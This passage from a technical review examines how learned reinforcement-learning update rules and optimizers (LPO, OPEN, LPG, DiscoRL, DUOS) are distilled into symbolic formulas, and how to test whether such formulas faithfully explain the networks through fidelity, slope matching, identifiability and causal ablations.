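| 1 | 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.73 | −3.55 |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.59 | −0.55 | −1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.97 | −1 |

The model's Ant function shares two features with LPO's heat map, a fading push for good actions and a rollback for bad ones. Its rollback begins at r ≈ 0.61. At these three points the function is closer to DPO than the formula that PySR distilled from an actual LPO network on the same task. The resemblance arises because the derivative of log r is 1/r, so a penalty written in log r weakens as r grows and strengthens as r shrinks. Penalising policy changes with a squared logarithm therefore produces something like cautious optimism and rollback, whether or not there is a network to imitate.

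Goldie and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by giving a language model a distilled formula as its starting point. That could remove the clutter of constants and repair faults such as the slope of the MinAtar formula. But if the language model edits the formula to raise the agents' scores, each accepted change may make it match the network less closely. The search would also have to reward agreement with the network's outputs if the formula is still meant to describe the network.

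## Rules with too many inputs for a single formula

Symbolic distillation worked for LPO, which has two basic inputs, but failed for the feed-forward version of OPEN, which has 20. Recurrent rules such as LPG are even harder to distil because their output also depends on earlier inputs, and Goldie and colleagues did not try to turn recurrent rules into formulas. Researchers have instead interpreted parts of these rules, and have learned the most when the outputs have a known meaning.

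### Counting variables and expressions

A formula has no hidden state, so every past input it uses must be a separate variable. Zheng and colleagues needed only 20 variables for their LSTM optimizer because it had one input and they used a 20-step window. Goldie and colleagues count 19 inputs for LPG, so the same window would require 19 × 20 = 380 variables, and OPEN's 20 inputs would require 400. The LPG figure may be too low. Goldie and colleagues list its inputs as four single numbers and two vectors of equal length, which add up to an even number whatever that length is, so 19 presumably counts the vectors in some condensed form.

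The number of possible formulas grows much faster than the number of variables. Suppose a formula uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. If its expression tree has n tips, each holding one of v variables, the number of possible trees is

$$\frac{(2n-2)!}{n!\,(n-1)!}\;4^{\,n-1}\;v^{\,n}.$$

The fraction counts the tree shapes, the power of 4 counts the operator choices, and the last factor counts the variable choices. Each tree has 2n − 1 nodes.

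| Nodes | 2 variables | 20 variables | 380 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 19 | 1.3 × 10¹² | 1.3 × 10²² | 8.0 × 10³⁴ |
| 39 | 5.1 × 10²⁶ | 5.1 × 10⁴⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁷² |

Many of these trees are equivalent, since a + b and b + a count separately, but constants and functions such as tanh would add far more trees. PySR doesn't need to try every tree, because it keeps small changes that improve the fit, and it found usable formulas for LPO with a limit of 40 nodes. But with 380 variables, a random change will rarely add one that matters, and PySR may never find a first improvement to build on.

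The size limit is an even simpler obstacle. Goldie and colleagues allowed optimizer formulas up to 60 nodes. A tree of that size has at most 30 leaves, so it can include no more than 30 of the 380 variables, or 15 if each has its own coefficient. Using every variable once takes 759 nodes, and a formula that long would hardly be readable.

Goldie and colleagues suggest testing whether the search scales better if a neural network first compresses the inputs. This could shorten the formula, but its variables would then be outputs of a network that nobody has interpreted. That would be less of a problem only if people could say what the compressed inputs mean.

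### Slicing a rule that changes over time

A rule with three inputs can still be plotted if one of them is held fixed. Jackson and colleagues did this for TA-LPO, their temporally aware version of LPO, which depends on the probability ratio r, the advantage A and the fraction t of training completed. They fixed t at the start, middle and end of training, and for each value drew the same kind of heat map of the slope that Lu and colleagues had drawn for LPO.

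The structure of the network makes these slices easy to interpret. Its inputs are LPO's eight quantities x, followed by the same eight multiplied by t. Since its layers have no biases, the hidden layer computes

$$\sigma\big(W_1x + t\,W_2x\big) = \sigma\big((W_1 + t\,W_2)\,x\big),$$

where W₁ and W₂ are the weights for the two groups of inputs and σ is the activation function. At any fixed t, TA-LPO is therefore an ordinary LPO network, and its first-layer weights move in a straight line from W₁ to W₁ + W₂ as training goes on. One could fit a separate formula to each slice, as Lu and colleagues did for LPO, and then work out how its constants change with t.

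The start and the end of training look like opposites:

| Actions | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Good and already likelier | The update keeps raising their probability | The update lowers it again |
| Bad and already rarer | The update raises their probability again | The update keeps lowering it |

The first map closely resembles LPO's. By the end of training, rollback applies to the good actions instead. Jackson and colleagues describe this as a switch from optimism to pessimism. Changing the two constants in DPO's formula could not reproduce this switch, because only the branch for negative advantages can reverse the slope. The formula would have to swap its two branches during training.

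They also conclude that the rule encourages entropy early and discourages it late, because the average slope is positive in the first map and negative in the last. This argument is weaker than it looks. The ratio r always averages 1 over the old policy's actions, because the new policy's probabilities add up to 1. An equal push on every sampled action therefore cancels out on average and leaves the entropy unchanged. Any effect on entropy must come from differences in the push between actions, which the average slope doesn't capture. The claim about early training has better support, because Lu and colleagues measured higher entropy under LPO, whose map has the same features.

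TA-LPO's scores often overtook PPO's only towards the end of training, which is consistent with a schedule that explores first and exploits later. The exact timing is uncertain because there were only three seeds per environment.

Jackson and colleagues also gave LPG two new inputs, the fraction of training completed and the logarithm of the total training length. LPG has too many inputs for a heat map, so they trained agents for different lengths of time and measured how the policies changed. With the original LPG, policy entropy fell on the same schedule regardless of training length. With the new version, it fell more slowly in longer runs and reached a similar minimum in all but the shortest runs. These curves show that the rule adapts to the time available, but not which calculation inside the network produces the adaptation.

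### LPG's prediction vector

Many hand-written rules train a critic, which predicts a single number for each state, the expected return. LPG replaces this number with a vector y whose meaning is left to meta-training. A recurrent network goes backwards through a stretch of experience. At each step it receives the reward, a flag for the end of an episode, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, and the agent's vectors for the current and the next state. It returns two targets, π̂ for the policy and ŷ for the vector. As Jackson and colleagues write it, the agent's parameters then change in proportion to

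$$\mathbb{E}\Big(\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) \;-\; \alpha_y\,\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}\big(y_\theta\,\|\,\hat y\big)\Big).$$

The first term is the standard policy gradient with π̂ in place of the advantage, so a positive π̂ makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The second term moves the agent's vector towards ŷ at a rate set by α_y. This outer equation is already readable, but the network that computes π̂ and ŷ is hard to turn into a formula because it uses the vectors, and nobody assigned them a meaning.

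Oh and colleagues (2020) investigated whether meta-learning could find alternatives to value functions. They report that LPG found one and also learned to bootstrap, which means updating the prediction for one state from the prediction for the next. A hand-written critic does this with the target r + γV(s′), where r is the reward (not the probability ratio) and V(s′) is the value of the next state. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the next state's value is 10, the target is 10. LPG can do something similar because it receives the next state's vector, but its target has many entries and no published equation.

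Jackson and colleagues point out that the vector can hold information other than value, such as which states the agent visits. Looking for this information entry by entry may not work. Shuffling the entries and rearranging the network's weights to match leaves the rule unchanged, so an entry's position means nothing. Two training runs could also spread the same information differently across their vectors. It makes more sense to ask what one can predict from the whole vector.

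### What DiscoRL reads and outputs

DiscoRL builds on the same idea at a much larger scale. Its meta-network takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input, according to *GREMLIN*, and outputs target probabilities for the actions and target values for the predictions. An ordinary gradient step then moves the agent's outputs towards these targets. In *GREMLIN*'s implementation, the predictions include a 600-entry vector.

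The last step is again simple. Suppose an agent has three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the meta-network returns the targets 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With the usual cross-entropy loss, gradient descent changes the score behind each probability in proportion to the target minus the current probability. These differences are +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. Recording the targets during training shows which actions the rule favours, but explaining the rule requires explaining why the meta-network returned those targets, such as 0.7 for the first action.

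A formula for that target would need thousands of variables. *GREMLIN* trains agents on stretches of 28 steps, so the 600-entry vector alone supplies 28 × 600 = 16,800 numbers per stretch, about 44 times as many as LPG's 380. This count leaves out the rule's longer memory. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* notes that freezing the meta-network's weights doesn't freeze its state, which includes recurrent memory and running averages that keep changing while the agent learns.

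Oh and colleagues released the code and weights of Disco103 under an open licence, so others who want to find a formula for the rule can generate as many inputs and outputs as they like.

### What its predictions contain

Oh and colleagues analysed the agents' predictions instead of looking for a formula. They found that the predictions capture important features of events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and the future entropy of the policy. They call these meanings novel because nobody had told the agents to predict either quantity.

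The signals for large rewards and future entropy both contain information that a value function doesn't. If one state leads to a certain reward of 10 and another to a 10% chance of 100, the expected return is 10 in both cases, but a signal for large rewards can differ between them. Future entropy measures how undecided the agent will be in later states, not how much reward it will get. It might indicate where more learning is needed, although that is only a guess at its purpose.

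The finding covers only two quantities, large rewards and entropy, while the vector has 600 entries that could hold much more information. Even a complete list of what the predictions contain would not give the targets, because the meta-network computes those from the predictions together with the actions and rewards. Someone who knows that a large reward is likely soon still can't work out whether the next target for an action will be 0.6 or 0.7.

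The fixed-point analysis of small recurrent optimizers gave equations of this kind. But DiscoRL's inputs include predictions that the rule keeps changing, so the same method would need to treat the agent and the rule as one system.

### Disco103 outside its training conditions

Without a formula for Disco103, researchers have to run it to find out how it will behave with an unfamiliar kind of agent. Oh and colleagues discovered the rule on Atari games and two other collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They report that it also performs well on unseen environments, such as the survival game Crafter, and with agents much larger than those used to discover it.

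*GREMLIN*, by contrast, used small agents that received short lists of numbers instead of images and trained for 4 million steps. The table compares its average scores, over five agents per task, with those of an untrained rule and of DQN, a standard hand-written method that learns to estimate future reward.

| Task | Untrained rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −97 | −82 |
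| LunarLander | −185 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.42 | 1.55 | 9.18 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 trailed DQN on four of the six tasks. Its lead on Seaquest is well within the variation between agents, so Qbert is the only convincing win. On Breakout, its agents scored barely more than those of an untrained rule. Oh and colleagues discovered Disco103 on a set of Atari games that included Breakout, so the game being unfamiliar can't explain the low score. The agents' inputs, size and training time all differed from those in discovery, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. A learning rate that suits large agents may also be wrong for small ones.

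*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* also changed the environment, by adding a partner that learns. In a short navigation task, the team's return under Disco103 rose by 1.07. But when the trained agent played with the partner's untrained version, the return was 0.12 lower than before training, so the gain came from the partner and from how the two had adapted to each other. In the cooking game Overcooked, Disco103 agents scored 9.96 on average with unfamiliar partners, compared with 2.99 for MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, even though MAPPO scored 18.49 with its usual partner.

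In the same paper, one prediction spread out over 600 bins with a learning partner until it was close to maximum entropy, so it carried little information about what would happen next. The meanings that Oh and colleagues found in single-agent games may therefore not hold here. The reported entropy is 8.485 nats (units based on natural logarithms), but a single distribution over 600 bins can't exceed ln 600, or 6.40 nats. The figure may combine several distributions, or it may be in bits, which would put it at 92% of the maximum of 9.23.

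### A learned rule for shaping opponents

The same questions arise when the other player is a rival. Opponent shaping means choosing one's own updates to steer what an opponent learns. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) meta-trained a recurrent rule for this, called DUOS. They don't distil it into a formula, but two of their measurements help to interpret it.

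The first comes from Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a small grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong ones. A recurrent network reads 73 numbers after each episode, and a second network then outputs a multiplier α between −1 and 1 for each of nine situations, defined by the coins the players last collected. The agent then changes its policy in the direction

$$\sum_{c=1}^{9}\alpha_c\,G_c,$$

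where G_c is the ordinary policy gradient from the steps taken in situation c. Each of those steps contributes its estimated advantage times the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability. If every multiplier is 1, this is REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992. Lee and colleagues measured the multipliers after meta-training and found that all of them lay between 0.99 and 1.00.

For practical purposes, the formula for this rule is α = 1. The rule has many inputs and a memory, but the researchers didn't need symbolic regression to find the formula because each output has a known meaning and turned out to be nearly constant. They attribute the lack of shaping to the rule's form, which can only rescale a REINFORCE step. The values are also at the top of the permitted range. Since the step grows with the multiplier, the outer loop may simply have converged on the largest step available.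 Repeating the experiment with a higher ceiling could test this.

The second measurement comes from the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, where DUOS did learn to shape. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if both cooperate, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. The agent's policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. After every match of 20 rounds, the recurrent network takes 50 numbers as input, and the rule changes each of the five probabilities. The full history of 50 matches contains 2,500 inputs, which is again too many for a single formula.

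Against an opponent that follows its own gradient, DUOS ended up cooperating in 16.4% of rounds while the opponent cooperated in 92.9%. Lee and colleagues tested whether DUOS had found a fixed strategy that makes cooperation the opponent's best reply, or had led the opponent to cooperate through a sequence of changing strategies. They held the agent's final policy fixed from the first match and let the same opponent learn against it. The opponent then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds in the last match, and the agent's reward fell from 4.39 to 1.37 points per round. The final strategy therefore can't produce the cooperation by itself, and the opponent's behaviour depends on the order in which DUOS changes its policy.

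## Testing whether a formula explains the network

Lee and colleagues found out how DUOS gets its opponent to cooperate by interfering with it: when they froze its final policy, most of the cooperation disappeared. Researchers have rarely tested recovered formulas in this way. They usually compare the formula's outputs with the network's, or compare the agents that the two have trained, and treat a good result as evidence that the formula is what the network learned. That conclusion combines three claims:

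- The formula gives the same outputs as the network (fidelity).
- It trains agents equally well (performance).
- It works for the same reason, so that changing an input or removing a feature affects the formula and the network alike (mechanism).

A formula can have high fidelity and train badly, and it can match the network on both counts and still work differently.

### Small errors that spoil training

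Suppose a formula reproduces a learned drift function exactly, except for an added ripple of 0.01·sin(100r). Its values are never off by more than 0.01. If the drift values in the test data have a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula's R² is 0.995. But training uses only the drift function's slope, and the ripple adds cos(100r) to that slope, an error that varies between −1 and 1. For an action with an advantage of 1 inside PPO's band, the correct push is 1 at every ratio. With the ripple, the push goes from 0 to 2 and back each time r changes by 0.063. For an advantage of 0.5, the push sometimes has the wrong sign.

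A search that favours short formulas is unlikely to add such a ripple, but milder versions of the problem occur. The drift formula that Goldie and colleagues distilled after meta-training on MinAtar gives a drift of about 0.012 at A = 1 and r = 1.02. If the network's drift is close to zero there, the error adds only about 0.0001 to the squared-error loss. But the formula's slope at that point is nearly 0.6, which removes more than half of the push. The search may not have introduced this slope, because LPO's network only has to be flat in a tiny interval around r = 1 and could rise just as steeply outside it. Comparing the slopes of the formula and the network at r = 1.02 would show whether it did.

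When a formula replaces the network in a learned optimizer, each step adds the formula's error to the parameters, so it matters whether the errors cancel out. An error of 0.00041, the size of the constant in the near-constant OPEN formula from Ant, adds up to 4.1 over 10,000 steps if it has the same direction at every step. Errors of the same size with random signs would typically add up to only 0.041, because their total grows with the square root of the number of steps. If the network's steps have a standard deviation of 0.003, R² is 0.98 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

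The gradient can limit the damage if the formula otherwise follows it. Near a minimum where the gradient is hx, a rule with learning rate η and constant error b gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta h\,x_t + b,$$

which comes to rest at x = b/(ηh). With η = 0.01 and h = 1, the parameter ends up 0.041 away from the minimum. With h = 0.01, it moves towards a point 4.1 away, and in a completely flat direction nothing stops it.

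Formulas that fit the network more closely have often trained better too, so fit is some evidence of performance. This was the case when Goldie and colleagues chose formulas by lowest error alone. Zheng and colleagues report that the fit of their formulas improved with complexity and then got worse, and their most complex formula also trained very badly.

Goldie and colleagues write that returns in the meta-training environments verify whether distillation succeeded. Those returns can show that a formula is a usable substitute for the network, but they are weaker evidence that it explains the network. Drift functions as different as DPO and the formula distilled from Ant can earn similar returns, so an unfaithful formula could pass the check.

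### Formulas that the data cannot tell apart

Near r = 1, the inputs r − 1 and log r are almost equal. At r = 1.1 they are 0.100 and 0.095. For ratios spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, their correlation is 0.9997, so it is hard to tell from data in that range which of them a drift function depends on. Statisticians call a model non-identifiable when different versions of it fit the available data equally well.

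The choice matters further from 1. DPO uses log r for bad actions. The table compares its slope at A = −1 with that of a variant that uses r − 1 instead and keeps the same constant of 0.6:

| r | r − 1 | log r | Slope of DPO | Slope of the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.100 | −0.105 | −0.97 | −0.97 |
| 0.8 | −0.200 | −0.223 | −0.84 | −0.90 |
| 0.7 | −0.300 | −0.357 | −0.59 | −0.79 |
| 0.5 | −0.500 | −0.693 | 0.34 | −0.53 |
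| 0.25 | −0.750 | −1.386 | 2.85 | −0.28 |

At r = 0.9, the two slopes agree to two decimal places. At r = 0.5, DPO raises the action's probability again, while the variant still lowers it. The variant never reverses the update because its slope lacks the factor of 1/r that produces rollback. Someone with data only for ratios from 0.9 to 1.1 therefore couldn't tell whether the rule has rollback. Lu and colleagues could see the rollback because their heat map covered much smaller ratios.

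With many inputs, the problem is harder to spot. The two formulas that Zheng and colleagues found for one LSTM optimizer, with and without functions such as sinh, fit it almost equally well. Both have the form

$$\Delta x_t = -0.02\,g_t - 0.01\,\text{sign}(g_t\,g_{t-1})\,S,$$

where S combines the sizes of recent gradients. One version of S leaves out the gradient from two steps ago, and the other gives it a large weight. Take a history in which the current and previous gradients are 1 and all older ones are 0. Both formulas return a step of −0.034. Now change the gradient from two steps ago to 2. The first formula still returns −0.034, but the second returns −0.043. Feeding both histories to the LSTM would show which formula comes closer to what it does.

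The most informative inputs are those on which the candidate formulas disagree most. Researchers who apply symbolic regression to physical systems may need a new experiment for each such input, but running a trained network on any input takes very little computation. Zheng and colleagues instead checked their fits by plotting the outputs of the network and the formula against one input at a fixed moment in training. Such a plot can confirm how the output varies with that input, but it doesn't test how the inputs interact.

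### Inputs from real training runs

Synthetic inputs that cover a wide range help to distinguish candidates such as r − 1 and log r, but a formula that fits well over a wide range may fit badly over the narrow range that occurs in training. Suppose the formula's typical error is 0.05 in both ranges. If the network's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the synthetic inputs, R² is 0.99. If the standard deviation is only 0.05 on inputs from real training, R² on those inputs is zero, and a constant would fit them just as well.

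One can test a formula by recording the network's inputs during real runs and keeping some of them out of the fit. The held-out inputs should come from whole runs, because consecutive steps of the same run are often nearly identical.

Zheng and colleagues fit their formulas to inputs from real runs, but the LSTM produced the updates in those runs. When the formula replaces the LSTM, its errors change the parameters, which can produce gradients that the LSTM might never have received. A stricter test is to train agents with the formula, record its inputs, and calculate the update the network would have produced for each one. This matters especially in reinforcement learning, where a different policy also collects different data. Two of the optimizer formulas that Goldie and colleagues distilled returned invalid numbers only outside the meta-training environments.

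### Matching slopes as well as values

The usual way of distilling a network makes no use of its slopes. As *Improved knowledge distillation by utilizing backward pass knowledge in neural networks* (2023) points out, the standard loss matches the outputs of teacher and student on the training samples but not their gradients. Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, added the gradients to the loss:

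$$\sum_i \Big( \big(f(x_i)-m(x_i)\big)^2 + \big\lVert \nabla f(x_i)-\nabla m(x_i)\big\rVert^2 \Big)$$

Here f is the teacher, m is the student, and the gradients are with respect to the inputs. The method is named after Sobolev spaces, in which the distance between two functions depends on their derivatives as well as their values. For the sine ripple, the first term averages 0.00005 and the second 0.5, so an error that barely affected the ordinary loss dominates the new one.

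Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that, for any finite set of points and any two functions, some ReLU network has the values of the first function and the slopes given by the second at all those points. A perfect fit to 5,000 samples therefore puts no limit on how wrong a flexible student's slopes can be at those samples. A short formula has much less freedom. For example, values at four points determine a cubic polynomial, as do values and slopes at two points.

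They tested the method on seven standard functions with 20, 100 or 10,000 samples. Matching slopes reduced the test error on six of them, often by orders of magnitude. The exception was Ackley's function, whose surface is covered in small bumps, but matching slopes helped there too once there were enough samples. They also distilled agents that play Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders into smaller networks. On held-out episodes, the smaller networks trained to match slopes chose actions more like the original agents' actions, although the gain on Pong was small. The experiment didn't measure game scores, so it is evidence that matching slopes makes the smaller networks more faithful copies, but not that it makes them play better.

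Calculating every derivative takes a lot of computation when a network has many inputs and outputs, so Czarnecki and colleagues match the derivatives only along random directions. *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) shows how the loss for the outputs determines the loss to use for the derivatives. A drift function requires much less computation because training needs only one derivative, ∂f/∂r. One could even fit a formula to that derivative directly and ignore the function's values. There doesn't seem to be a published symbolic distillation of a drift function that matches the derivative, either alone or along with the values.

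For an optimizer, the slope that the formula should match is the effective learning rate. This check would have flagged the near-constant OPEN formula immediately, because its effective learning rate is zero everywhere.

Matching slopes closely isn't always useful. LPO's slope changes sharply at its spikes near r = 1, so a loss that includes slopes would favor formulas that reproduce them, even though Lu and colleagues found no benefit from adding the spikes to DPO. Weighting each error by how often that combination of r and A occurs in training would at least keep rare features from dominating the fit.

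### Finding out whether the reason is the same

Two rules can agree throughout a run and still depend on different things. Suppose a network lowers its learning rate during training while the gradients halve in size every ten steps. One formula for the rate uses the step number, and the other uses the size of the gradient relative to the first one:

$$\eta = 0.1\cdot 2^{-t/10} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \eta = 0.1\,\frac{|g_t|}{|g_0|}$$

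The two formulas give the same rate at every step of that run, so they train the model equally well. But if a gradient of the original size arrives at step 50, the first formula gives a rate of 0.003 and the second gives 0.1. Only an experiment that varies gradient size independently of time can show which formula describes the network.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran an experiment of this type by feeding their optimizers only zeros. Two of the optimizers still followed their learning-rate schedules, so changes in the gradient could not be causing the schedules. The other two showed no clear schedule. For these, a formula that uses the step number might fit ordinary runs well but still describe the wrong mechanism.

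Another test is to remove the same feature from the network and the formula. To test rollback, one could set LPO's slope to zero wherever A is negative, r is below 1 and the slope is positive, then make the same change to DPO. If rollback works the same way in both rules, agents should lose about the same amount of return and entropy with either one. If only DPO got worse, LPO would presumably have another feature that compensates and that the formula lacks.

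Existing experiments cover parts of this test. Lu and colleagues added the spikes to DPO, but they don't report removing them from LPO, where the spikes might still matter. Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran the main mode of their simplest optimizer on its own and showed that it is sufficient. They don't report running the optimizer without that mode, which would have shown whether it is also necessary.

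### New seeds and equal tuning

A feature of a single trained network may be an accident of that run. If we have only one run and the feature appears in it, we can say with 95% confidence only that at least 5% of such runs would produce it. If the feature appears in all of five independent runs, that minimum rises to 55%, and with all of ten it rises to 74%.

It helps to repeat the formula search separately from the meta-training. If five searches on one network return formulas that behave differently, the search is unreliable. If the searches agree but five separately trained networks give different formulas, meta-training has several solutions. Running both checks could explain why the formula that Goldie and colleagues distilled from Ant looks so unlike DPO. Repeating the search on the same network would take far less compute than repeating the meta-training.

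Tuning can hide real differences between rules or create false ones. Suppose a formula always returns exactly half the network's step. If the steps average zero, the formula's R² is only 0.75, yet doubling its learning rate makes the two rules identical. Tuning can also help a poor copy match the network's performance. It is therefore best to measure fidelity before tuning, and to give the network, the formula and the hand-written baseline the same number of tuning trials when comparing performance. Equal trials still don't show how much each rule depends on good settings. Goldie and colleagues leave to future work whether rules written by language models are more sensitive to their settings than hand-designed ones.

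### The objection to surrogate models

Zheng and colleagues classify symbolic distillation as a surrogate-model method, which fits a simple model to a complicated one in order to explain it. Cynthia Rudin (2019) argued against this practice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She points out that a surrogate that always agreed with the original would make the original unnecessary. Any other surrogate is wrong about the original in some cases, and its users may not know which. Even where the two agree, the surrogate may rely on different inputs from the original. Rudin focuses on decisions in areas such as criminal justice and medicine, where a wrong explanation can harm someone, and recommends building an interpretable model from the start.

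The objection clearly applies to DM, the LSTM optimizer that receives raw gradients. Its formulas for the two smaller tasks miss about half of the variation in the steps, and two formulas that fit nearly equally well give weight to different gradients. The objection applies less to the RP optimizers, whose formulas fit much more closely. Unlike a court decision, an update rule is judged by the agents it trains, so isolated errors do less harm, though errors that always point in the same direction can still ruin a run.

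Zheng and colleagues defend distillation by arguing that nobody can tell from a network's weights whether its rule is simple. Their formulas for the RP optimizer were fairly simple, which they say made it safe to shrink the network. The smaller network reached a slightly lower average loss than the original, so the formulas led to a useful prediction. However, this evidence is limited because the difference in loss is well within the spread. The smaller network's success also shows only that a simple rule is enough for the task, and the larger network may have used a more complicated one.

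A stronger reply is that a distilled rule can replace the network it came from. Anyone who trains agents with DPO runs the formula, not the network. Lu and colleagues checked the drift conditions for that formula and measured its returns directly, so neither result depends on how closely DPO resembles LPO. On this view, the network was a way of finding DPO, which is an interpretable model of the kind Rudin recommends.

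This reply justifies using the formula as an algorithm but doesn't show that it explains the network. It also works only if the formula performs well enough to replace the network. PySR's formulas for OPEN don't, and DiscoRL has no published formula. As long as people keep using such networks, any formula that only approximates them is a surrogate, and Rudin's objection applies to it.
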